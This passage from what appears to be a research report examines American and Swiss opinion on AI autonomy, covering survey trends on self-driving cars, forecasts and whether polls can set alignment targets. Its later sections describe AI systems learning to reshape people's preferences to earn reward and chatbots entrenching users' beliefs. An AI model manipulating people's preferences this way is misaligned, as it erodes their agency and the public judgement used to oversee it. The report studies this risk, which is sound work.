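| 1991–2002 | +9.6 (+0.9 a year) | +4.9 (+0.4 a year) |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 (+1.3 a year) | +8.2 (+0.5 a year) |

The parts don't add up exactly to the observed changes, because opinion didn't move in a straight line. But cohort replacement contributed between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year for 45 years, close to what the formula gives for the cameras. Nearly all the variation in the speed of change came from change within cohorts.

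Before 1991 the two parts almost cancelled out. An analyst at the time could reasonably have concluded that people become less accepting as they age, so tolerance would never grow much. Alternatively, the AIDS epidemic may have been holding opinion back. After 1991, cohorts became more accepting as they aged, so ageing can't have made growth in tolerance impossible.

Some of the replacement effect also came from differences between cohorts in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for these, the effect for the whole period shrank by 46 percent. New cohorts without those differences might have changed the average less.

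Support for same-sex marriage rose from about 12 percent in 1988 to 59 percent in 2016, or 1.7 points a year. The sociologist Dawn Baunach decomposed the earlier part of this rise and attributed only about a third of it to generational replacement. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, used a panel from 2008 to 2016 and also considered the change too fast for replacement alone to explain.

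Pew Research Center's *Changing Minds* attributes more of the shift toward supporting same-sex marriage to generational replacement, and much of it to the arrival of the Millennials. In its survey, 14 percent of Americans said they had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage. That figure may be too low, since people whose views shifted gradually may not remember having opposed it.

However, Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* compared changes across a wide range of American attitudes and found that none had changed more than approval of same-sex marriage. Its pace of 1.7 points a year is therefore closer to a ceiling on sustained change than to a typical rate. In the long panels described earlier, people's attitudes drifted by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, or roughly 3 points on a question that divides the public evenly.

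The effect of generational replacement can also end. In *You Would Choose Now*, Downey analysed a question about whether homeowners should be free to refuse buyers because of their race. About 65 percent of Americans said yes in 1973, and fewer than 20 percent did in 2024. Opinion differed greatly between people born in 1900 and people born in 1960, but hardly at all among cohorts born since, so replacement will have no further effect once the older cohorts have died.

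Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that individuals changed their minds about same-sex relationships because campaigners presented the issue as one of civil rights, more people had openly gay friends and relatives, and states began to legalise same-sex marriage. Their study can't separate these causes. Personal experience and legal approval could plausibly raise tolerance of AI autonomy too. But an AI system can crash a car or take someone's job. A company can also replace a system that people have learned to tolerate with one that does far more, whereas the relationships people were judging in 2018 were much the same as those of 1973.

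### Fear of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. AAA, an American motoring organisation, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that 82 percent of Baby Boomers were afraid, compared with 69 percent of younger generations.

Fear of self-driving cars then dropped quickly, from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent that December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). It fell from 73 to 49 percent among Millennials and from 85 to 68 percent among Boomers (Korosec, 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*).

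In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By May, the share of American drivers afraid of self-driving cars had risen to 73 percent (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018), and it was still 71 percent in AAA's next annual survey (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*). It had dropped to 55 percent by 2022, then jumped to 68 percent in 2023 (Automotive Fleet, *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*). In 2025, 61 percent were afraid of self-driving cars, 26 percent were unsure and 13 percent would trust one (KQAK, *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*).

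Fear was 14 points lower in 2025 than in 2016, but only 2 points lower than in December 2017, so the size of the decline depends on the starting date. Millennials and Boomers differed by 12 to 19 points in 2017. With a gap of that size, generational replacement would reduce fear by 0.2 or 0.3 points a year, but measured fear repeatedly changed by 10 to 15 points in about a year or less.

The share who would trust a self-driving car was 15 percent in 2022, 9 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2025. The 2025 survey had a sample of 888 and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the rise from 2024 could be due to chance. Reports from 2026 differ on the direction of change. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found in June that awareness was growing faster than confidence. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have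 concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that people might be warming to the cars.

People can come to expect self-driving cars without wanting them. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that in October 2025, 31 percent of Americans thought self-driving cars would be common within five years, up from 19 percent in 2018. But the share who would own or lease one was 19 percent in both years, and the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars grew from 47 to 58 percent.

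### More assistance but less autonomy

Drivers have also become keener on cars that assist them and warier of cars that drive themselves. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is based on responses from about 2,000 licensed drivers a year, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains in charge. A Level 4 car drives itself under some conditions, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere.

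Over the six years, drivers' trust in Level 2 automation rose while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. They also became less comfortable with fully self-driving taxis, buses and private cars, but more comfortable with fully self-driving trains.

The foundation questioned 316 of these drivers near both the start and the end of the period. Of those who had preferred a Level 5 car, 57 percent later chose a lower level. Of those who had wanted almost no automation (Level 0), 48 percent later chose a higher one. Some of this movement is unsurprising, because people at either extreme can move in only one direction.

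That doesn't explain the overall shift, though. The foundation's figures imply that the share of drivers preferring Level 4 or 5 fell from 34 to 25 percent, as about 54 switched away from those levels and about 27 switched to them. The 316 drivers may not represent American drivers in general, but generational replacement played no part in the change, because the same people were surveyed both times.

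Level 2 features are now standard in many new cars, while few people have experienced Level 4. Drivers may therefore have grown comfortable with Level 2 by using it but worried about Level 4, which most had only read about. The Swiss surveys found a similar preference for AI that advises over AI that decides, but in those surveys even support for AI advice fell slightly.

### People who have ridden in one

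People who have ridden in a self-driving car are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In a February 2026 survey reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 40 percent of people who had ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 adults from around the same time, in which 72 percent of past riders and 21 percent of others said they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

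A single survey can't show that this experience shapes attitudes, as Batur and Pendyala say it does. Riders had chosen to get in, and they also differed from other people in education and age. About 18 percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. Among people aged 25 to 44, 13 percent had done so, compared with 1 percent of those 65 and older. As with the Danish ChatGPT users, many riders may have been favourable before they tried it.

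Even if riding caused the entire difference, it would take a lot of riding to change national opinion. Let s be the share of adults who have ridden in a self-driving car. The share who are comfortable would then be

comfort = 21 + 51 × s,

which gives about 25 percent at today's 7 percent of riders. For half of all adults to be comfortable, 57 percent would have to take a ride. If half of the difference were due to self-selection, the same number of rides would bring comfort to only about 38 percent.

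Experience also seems to affect some kinds of acceptance more than others. Riders were about three times as likely as other people to trust AI-powered transport and to support public investment in it. But they were just as likely to want a way to take control manually and a say for communities in how AI is used. About three-quarters of all adults wanted each of these. Riding may persuade people that a car drives well without making them willing to give up manual control.

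### What could raise tolerance

Useful experience with autonomous systems is the most promising influence on tolerance, although the evidence is mostly correlational. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that Americans are more likely to accept self-driving cars if they live in cities where Waymo operates. But companies have good reason to launch where people like new technology. Availability alone hasn't been enough in Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless taxi service, and that most doubted its safety. A far better test would be to offer free rides to people chosen at random and compare them with people who weren't offered any.

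Greater reliability should make people more accepting of AI autonomy, but perhaps less than engineers hope. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans, 53 percent were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and 42 percent would still refuse if it were completely safe (hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*). On these figures, perfect safety would win over only about 11 percent of the public. But people find it hard to imagine a perfectly safe car, and might react differently to years of good accident statistics.

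There is little direct evidence on how dependence and a lack of alternatives affect tolerance of AI autonomy, though both would certainly increase use. Someone whose town has replaced its bus drivers with software will still ride the bus, and someone whose bank has closed its branches will deal with the bank's AI system. It is less certain that they would come to approve. The American survey on supermarket discounts found that many people who would take a deal didn't think it was fair.

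Self-driving trains come closest to being an example of tolerance growing through habit. They were the form of full automation drivers were most comfortable with, and the only one they grew more comfortable with. Passengers have never controlled trains, and some cities have run driverless trains for decades. But running a train on a track also requires far fewer decisions than driving a taxi in traffic, so habit may not be the reason.

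### What could lower it

The evidence that accidents reduce tolerance is fairly strong. Fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points within about five months around the 2018 Uber crash, reversing most of the previous year's fall. No gradual process explains such a quick reversal, but the timing doesn't prove that the crash caused it, and other self-driving cars were in the news that spring. The effect seems to have lasted at least until the following year's survey. By 2022, fear was lower than before the crash, so one prominent death did not permanently turn the public against the cars.

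Job losses could matter more, because news about them may continue for years. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of Americans now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024, while 5 percent expect more jobs. In a University of California San Diego study of 4,631 Americans, most worried that driverless cars would eliminate jobs (HealthDay, 2026). Respondents' willingness to ride in one was related to their fears about employment and income inequality. One of the researchers told KPBS (2026) that people were considering "who benefits and who bears the costs".

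That study's data came from late 2021, before most Americans could have hailed a driverless taxi, and people who dislike the cars for other reasons may also mention jobs. Still, people outside the United States share the worry. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of eight nationalities, with 73 percent uneasy. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that they feared job losses most.

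Many people also worry about misuse, but there is less evidence that it changes their tolerance of AI autonomy. In 2025, 68 percent of the drivers the AAA Foundation asked about Level 5 cars were very or extremely concerned about hacking, and 61 percent about data privacy. But concerns about the higher levels of automation mostly showed no significant trend even as comfort with them fell, so a high level of worry can't by itself explain the decline. Polls before and after a serious attack on a fleet of cars would show how much misuse matters.

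### Forecasts for one, five and twenty years

The forecasts below are this report's own inferences from the evidence above, and their ranges rest on judgement rather than a statistical model. They concern the percentage of American adults who would let an AI system make a particular decision, with or without a person checking it, rather than only advise the person deciding. In Switzerland, the equivalent figure averaged about a third across seven decisions in 2023.

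In low-stakes decisions, such as sorting spam or rebooking a delayed train, a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. High-stakes decisions include releasing a prisoner, ending a patient's therapy and driving a car through traffic. The table gives the change from today's level in percentage points.

| Time and type of decision | No major shock, gradual improvement | Useful, reliable systems and few job losses | Serious accidents, misuse or heavy job losses |
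|---|---|---|---|
| One year, low stakes | −3 to +3 | +3 to +8 | −15 to −5 |
| One year, high stakes | −2 to +2 | 0 to +3 | −10 to −3 |
| Five years, low stakes | −3 to +7 | +8 to +20 | −10 to +3 |
| Five years, high stakes | −4 to +4 | +2 to +8 | −10 to 0 |
| Twenty years, low stakes | −5 to +15 | +20 to +35 | −10 to +10 |
| Twenty years, high stakes | −10 to +10 | +5 to +20 | −15 to +5 |

Generational replacement is too small to matter over one year. The large falls in the last column are possible because AAA's and Pew's figures have moved that far in a year or less. The gains are smaller because people need time to try a system and see that it works, although the drop in fear of self-driving cars during 2017 shows that opinion can also improve quickly.

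Over five years, generational replacement might raise or lower tolerance by up to 3 points. The ranges after a shock include a partial or full recovery, as happened between 2018 and 2022. They assume a single shock or a short series. If accidents or layoffs continued throughout the five years, tolerance could stay near the bottom of the range or fall below it.

Generational replacement could matter more over twenty years. If an age gap as wide as the one on self-driving taxis reflected lasting differences between cohorts, replacement would move opinion by about 12 points. But most age gaps on AI are narrower, and they don't all run in the same direction, so replacement could also lower tolerance. Tolerance of AI in low-stakes decisions would reach the upper limit, a rise of 35 points, only if it grew for twenty years at the unusually fast pace of support for same-sex marriage.

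Forecast rises in tolerance are smaller for high-stakes decisions mainly because experience seems to build trust without reducing the demand for human control. Forecast falls are smaller at first because fewer people would let AI make these decisions to begin with, so there is less room to fall.

For the coming year, the last column seems more likely than the middle one because expectations of job losses and young adults' concern have both risen. The twenty-year outcome depends much more on how the systems perform and what happens to employment, and present-day surveys cannot measure either.

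If acceptance of high-stakes AI decisions rose by more than 5 points in a year, in every age group and on an unchanged question, the one-year forecast ranges would be too cautious. If people randomly assigned free rides stopped asking for manual control, the distinction between trust and permission would be weaker than it looks, and the high-stakes forecasts would be too low. If the rides didn't affect people's comfort, the forecasts in the middle column would be too optimistic.

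The five-year forecasts would be wrong about recovery if a single accident reduced tolerance for five years without further bad news. If tolerance grew quickly during heavy job losses, the assumed link between employment and acceptance would be wrong. Generational replacement has a modest role in the twenty-year forecasts. That would need revising if the gap between new adults and the oldest adults reached 50 points or more and the new adults kept their views into their forties. Replacement would then move opinion by about 0.8 points a year, or 16 points in two decades, without anyone changing their mind.

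## Can polls serve as a target for aligning AI?

If a developer used polls to decide what its AI agent may do, the rules for the agent would shift as public opinion changed, and the agent itself might help change that opinion.

AI developers have so far only asked samples of people to propose rules for their models or to judge the models' answers. The developers have then decided themselves what to change.

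### How public input has reached AI developers

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source website for discussion in large groups, where they could vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

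In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used the votes to train a model. They kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates and rewrote what remained as a constitution, a list of principles for training. During training, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and further training favours answers that fit them better. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

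The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. It did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

So public input changed a model's behaviour without making it less capable on these tests. But both were research models, and the effect on Anthropic's products was small. In 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

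OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. A third of them were in the United States, and all could read English.

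Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer was a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. OpenAI then gave the same responses to an AI model and told it to rank them according to the Spec.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

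That 80 percent is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the responses in pairs, random guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying the Spec had also learned from human preference data, which might partly explain the agreement, whatever the Spec contained. Participants could rank only the answers that AI models had generated, although they could describe better ones in their own words.

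OpenAI used two methods to develop proposals for changing the Spec. In one, a researcher read the participants' judgements and drafted changes. In the other, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. Staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some, deferred some, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical.

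The reviewers considered risks that a participant judging one answer could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation under a permissive rule. They were also less willing to change rules with more authority over the model. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### What followed in 2026

OpenAI continued to treat public opinion as advice in 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) attributes many changes since the first version to public feedback, gathered through forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead.

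The October 2026 revision organised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because models that take more consequential actions need to understand human values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

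*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI will keep revising the document as it learns from research, use and feedback. But OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Members of the public can give instructions as individual users, but a public majority has no authority in this chain of command.

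Anthropic collected opinion on a much larger scale for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, using an AI system to interview users of its Claude models in 159 countries over a week in December 2025. The respondents had chosen to use Claude, and some people may be less critical of AI when an AI system asks the questions.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a survey of 51,993 Americans, including people who never use AI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, lists losing jobs as the most common worry, at 64 percent, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56 percent. Respondents could choose three hopes from a list of 17, and 48 percent chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

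It's less clear what Anthropic does with these answers. Its May 2026 post *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a series of conversations with people outside the company, which Anthropic hopes "might inform" the content of Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude was a list of rules in 2023 and is now a long description of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* states that many people at Anthropic and elsewhere contributed to it, "as did several Claude models", so earlier models have already helped to write the standard for later ones.

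All of these projects leave the final decision with the developer. Most concern chatbot answers, or hopes and fears about AI in general, rather than what an agent may do without permission. They also used different questions with different groups, so they can't show how opinion changed between 2023 and 2026.

### The feedback argument

The main objection to using current opinion as a target has three steps:

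1. What people accept depends partly on the systems they live with.
2. Developers influence which systems people live with.
3. A developer that fits its systems to current opinion is therefore fitting them partly to the effects of its earlier systems.

Few people would dispute that developers influence which technologies people live with, but it's less certain how much this affects what people accept. People who have experience with self-driving cars tend to be more comfortable with them, partly because those who were already comfortable are more likely to try them. The Swiss and American surveys on AI recorded falling acceptance or rising concern after chatbots became common. The argument doesn't require acceptance to rise, since a backlash is also an effect of the system, but its consequences are very different from those of growing acceptance.

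Developers might also influence public opinion by publishing poll results. In Jacobi and Jaeger's experiment, learning the majority view changed people's judgements about privacy. Similarly, if a company announces that 80 percent of people agree with its rules, agreement might be higher in the next survey just because of the announcement. Nobody seems to have tested this with rules for AI.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described one way circumstances can shape what people want. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. It stops wanting them because it can't have them, without choosing to change its mind. Elster called this an adaptive preference. The fox's contentment is therefore poor evidence that it is no worse off without the grapes.

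Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to a city and comes to like it has learned something about cities and will still know it after moving back to the country. An adaptive preference, by contrast, should weaken once the missing option becomes available again.

Suppose every company in an industry has replaced its managers with AI systems. An employee who is resigned to this still wants a human manager and will say so in a well-designed survey. An employee whose preference has adapted will say that an AI manager is fine. Questions that separate resignation from approval can't detect the adaptation, because this employee sincerely approves. A better test would be to offer a human manager with no trade-offs and see whether the old preference returns.

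### An example with two targets

A small example shows how feedback could matter. Take the earlier scale of AI autonomy from 0 to 10. Let a be the highest level that a typical person accepts, and x the level at which the developer's system operates. Each year, acceptance moves part of the way towards the system people are living with:

next year's a = a + h × (x − a)

Here h measures how strongly people adapt. Suppose that h is 0.3 and that acceptance starts at level 4.

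Two developers try to match public opinion but overshoot by one level, perhaps because their polls count resigned people as willing. The first repeats its poll every year and sets x at a + 1 each time. The second makes the mistake once, sets x at 5, and never changes it.

| Year | Yearly target: accepted level | Yearly target: system's level | Fixed target: accepted level | Fixed target: system's level |
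|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The two developers start with the same public and the same error, but after ten years their systems are three levels apart. The system with the yearly target is never more than one level above current opinion, so no single poll would reveal a growing problem. Comparing the system with the original poll would show that it is four levels above what people first accepted.

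The drift depends on how the developer errs in matching opinion. If the developer matched it exactly, acceptance and the system would both stay at level 4, however strongly people adapted. If the errors were random, opinion would wander up and down instead of rising steadily. The feedback argument is strongest when the developer has a reason to err in the same direction every year. For example, the developer might count resignation as consent, or face commercial pressure to do a little more than people currently allow.

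The result reverses if h is −0.3, meaning that people become less accepting when a system exceeds what they want. With the yearly target, acceptance falls to level 1 after ten years and the system drops to level 2. With the fixed target, the system stays at level 5 while opposition compounds, and by the seventh year people accept no autonomy. A fixed target is therefore not always safer, and recent surveys on AI look more like this case than the one in the table.

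### Which opinion should judge the result?

In the example, people at the start would object to a system at level 8, while people ten years later would find it only slightly excessive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this kind of problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

They began with a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and the system chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function does not usually change.

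Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, which stands for what the person currently wants, and let the system's actions change θ. The same step can then have two different scores:

R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

An AI system rewarded for satisfying a person's preferences can do more of what the person wants, or it can change the person so that they want what it already does. A video service, for example, can find better videos for its viewers or make them content with worse ones. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods may reward the second strategy even if no engineer intends it.

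They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for. The table applies five of them to the developer with the yearly target.

| Whose preferences count | Judgement in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences at the start | The system ends four levels too high | Ignores anything people learn |
| People's preferences at each moment | The system is one level too high every year | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
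| People's preferences at the end | The system is within the limit for six years, then up to one level too high | Can reward steering people towards convenient final preferences |
| The preferences people would have had without the system's influence | Probably the same as at the start | Nobody can observe those preferences |
| Every set of preferences people might come to hold | The system may do only what all of them would approve | Rules out most useful actions |

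Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. Some definitions may be better than others in particular situations, but a developer who chooses a better formula must still judge which changes in people are legitimate.

Their model applies most directly to a system that learns to influence people because doing so increases its reward. In the example, the developer simply makes a mistake each year, and its system has no goal of changing anyone's mind. If the developer also trained the system to earn approval in the next poll, the drift could be faster, because training would then reward whatever raised approval.

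### Replies to the argument

One objection to freezing the target is that it would preserve today's errors. In 1973, most Americans thought that homeowners should be free to refuse buyers because of their race. A system permanently fitted to that year's opinion would have kept helping people discriminate long after most Americans had rejected the practice. Today's majorities are probably wrong about some things too. This is a strong objection to freezing the whole target, but not to freezing parts of it.

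Another reply is that people may change their minds because they have learned something. If the system in the example proves reliable and useful at level 8, the public was too cautious at the start, and the yearly target led to a better level than the fixed one. The numbers in the table are the same whether people learned or adapted, so telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as accident records or whether people keep their new view when offered the old alternative.

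However, opinion that changes with experience isn't always better informed, because one vivid error can outweigh a good record that people haven't seen. Flanders and Nungsari cite experiments in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans on average.

Polls may also make a developer's choices more legitimate. OpenAI introduced its 2025 project with the principle that "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave". But consulting people does not in itself give them power, and OpenAI worried that a process with many automated parts might not be legitimate enough because people would find it hard to follow. Anthropic's June 2026 survey raises a more basic difficulty, since 71 percent of respondents wanted AI regulated and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to manage what they build. A developer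 that took those answers as its target would have to let someone else set the limits on its AI.

Polls are probably most useful for detecting objections. If people tend to adapt to whatever surrounds them, their approval of an existing system may come from habit, so it is weak evidence that the system is acceptable. Objections that persist despite years of habit are much stronger evidence that it is unacceptable. A developer could therefore let a rise in objections trigger a review or an extra human check, and refuse to expand an agent's powers based on approval alone.

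Under that rule, a brief panic could keep a useful medical system out of hospitals, which would harm patients. The review would need a deadline for the developer to justify or lift the restriction.

Finally, opinion may adapt less than the argument assumes. Americans' privacy expectations barely changed in the two years after the *Riley* ruling, and their ratings of most police methods did not become more lenient over thirty years. If h were 0.02 in the example instead of 0.3, ten years of yearly updating would raise acceptance by only 0.2 levels. But most people rarely experience a police search, and they may deal with an AI agent every day. So although the privacy studies are a good reason not to assume that h is large, they are weak evidence that it is close to zero for AI.

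### Repeating the measurement and asking for reasons

The easiest remedy is to date every measurement and repeat it with the same wording. The developer in the example could then detect the drift by comparing its system with the poll from year 0 as well as the latest one. OpenAI has published the data from its 2025 project, so researchers could put the same prompts and responses to new participants each year. They would still have to check that people understood the questions the same way, since the meaning of "AI" keeps changing.

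Repeated polls alone can't show what caused a change in acceptance. To find the cause, a developer could introduce a system in some randomly chosen regions before others and survey all of them. In the example, acceptance would stay at level 4 in regions without the system and reach level 7 after ten years in regions with it. The three-level difference would be the system's effect. A real comparison would be less exact, because people in the waiting regions would hear about the system. It also wouldn't show whether opinions changed through learning or adaptation, or settle which year's opinion ought to count.

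A developer learns more by asking why people accept AI, and under what conditions, than by asking only whether they do. Flanders and Nungsari describe two reasons people may view AI favourably. Some may trust institutions to govern it well, while others may distrust the people it would replace, such as corrupt officials. Both groups would give the same answer in a poll, but evidence that a regulator had failed might turn the first group against AI without changing the second group's view. Flanders and Nungsari's data can't show how common either reason is.

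They did find that the same value can relate to opinion on AI differently in different groups. Secular reasoning went with favourable views of AI among respondents they call secular moderate pluralists. Among people who trusted institutions and took part in civic life, it seemed to go with less favourable views, though the evidence was weaker. A developer that inferred views on AI from general values would therefore misjudge some people.

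The conditions people attach to their acceptance should also stay meaningful for longer than their overall verdicts. "An agent may move my money if I can reverse the transfer for a day" still makes sense after the agent improves, whereas "I accept level 4" may not. But the developer has to turn many particular statements into a rule, which OpenAI admits is "not an exact science". In its project, the automated method missed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, and a researcher had to notice this. People's reasons can also change as they adapt, so someone used to constant monitoring may stop thinking of privacy as a reason.

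### Deliberation and idealised preferences

Most survey respondents answer quickly, without hearing opposing arguments. OpenAI's participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. The company concluded that future methods should give people more context and more time to deliberate. Informed deliberation provides both by having a varied group hear evidence, question experts and discuss the trade-offs before deciding.

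In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence matters for the feedback argument because a developer that chooses the questions and the experts can influence the answers even without deploying an AI system.

Deliberation can correct factual mistakes and expose people to objections they may have forgotten or never heard. It would probably work less well against a shifted baseline, because assembly members would arrive with the expectations of the society around them. To counter this, organisers could include people from places where the technology is rare, or present records of how things worked before it arrived. Assemblies are also slow compared with AI development, and people who only watched or read about the discussion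 may not accept its conclusions.

A more ambitious target is people's idealised preferences, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". In principle, this addresses the feedback argument, because well-informed people would discount preferences they held only out of habit. But nobody can poll these idealised people, so somebody has to decide what they would know and how they would reason, and the result depends on those choices.

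*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in its October 2026 Spec, OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, the model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns against a model that replaces people's judgement with its own, whether about a user's true wishes or about the choices of a future society. The model is not supposed to treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

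The same restriction makes sense for public opinion. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that people would accept level 7 after ten years with its system. The developer still wouldn't have permission to start at level 7, because the people affected haven't yet had the experience that would persuade them. It could use the prediction to design a trial and ask them to consent to the trial.

### Rights that a majority cannot waive

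Some protections could stay fixed however public opinion changed. A developer might guarantee that people can always appeal to a human against a decision about their liberty, or that an agent will never resist being switched off. In the example of the yearly target, a permanent limit at level 6 would stop the target in its fourth year, long before level 8. The rest of the target could still follow opinion, so developers would not lock in every present-day error.

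Rights are especially useful when a practice harms few people. A majority might sincerely accept automated decisions about parole because most of them will never be in prison. Repeating the poll or improving its questions would not solve that problem.

Someone must still choose the rights, and a mistaken choice is hard to correct. The wording also matters. A right against "unreasonable" monitoring would depend on public opinion again once a court or developer asked what people consider reasonable, much as critics say happens under the *Katz* test. Changing expectations would have less effect on a right to a human decision within ten days.

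A right in a company's own document also depends on the company's commitment to it. OpenAI has some rules that users and developers can't override, but it can move a rule to a lower level of authority. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision did this to the rule on controlling and communicating side effects, which users can now explicitly override. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, this changed little in practice. Even so, a law or an independent body would make a right harder to weaken.

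### Modelling moral change

Researchers could try to model how values change instead of choosing between a fixed target and the latest poll. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this, called ProgressGym. They trained language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to represent the values of each period. The tests measure whether an alignment method can follow values as they change, predict how they will change next, or cope when the AI also influences the people it is learning from.

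The last task directly addresses the feedback argument, and researchers can use the tests to compare methods before using them on real people. But the historical texts come mostly from each period's literate minority, and the values they express changed over centuries, whereas opinion on AI can change in months.

Predicting that people will accept something also doesn't justify it. A method that extrapolated the trend in the example would predict that people will accept level 10 after twenty years. If it treated the trend as moral progress, it might recommend moving there early, although the whole rise came from a repeated error in the developer's polls. To avoid this, a researcher would have to separate changes that people have good reasons for from changes that the system caused in some other way, and historical examples of the two aren't labeled.

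In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such feedback in actual use of AI. They proposed that language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. They simulated this process and analysed records of chatbot conversations, where they found lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after the release of new GPT versions. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or were used for different tasks. A loss of diversity also doesn't show whether the ideas that spread were better than the ones they replaced.
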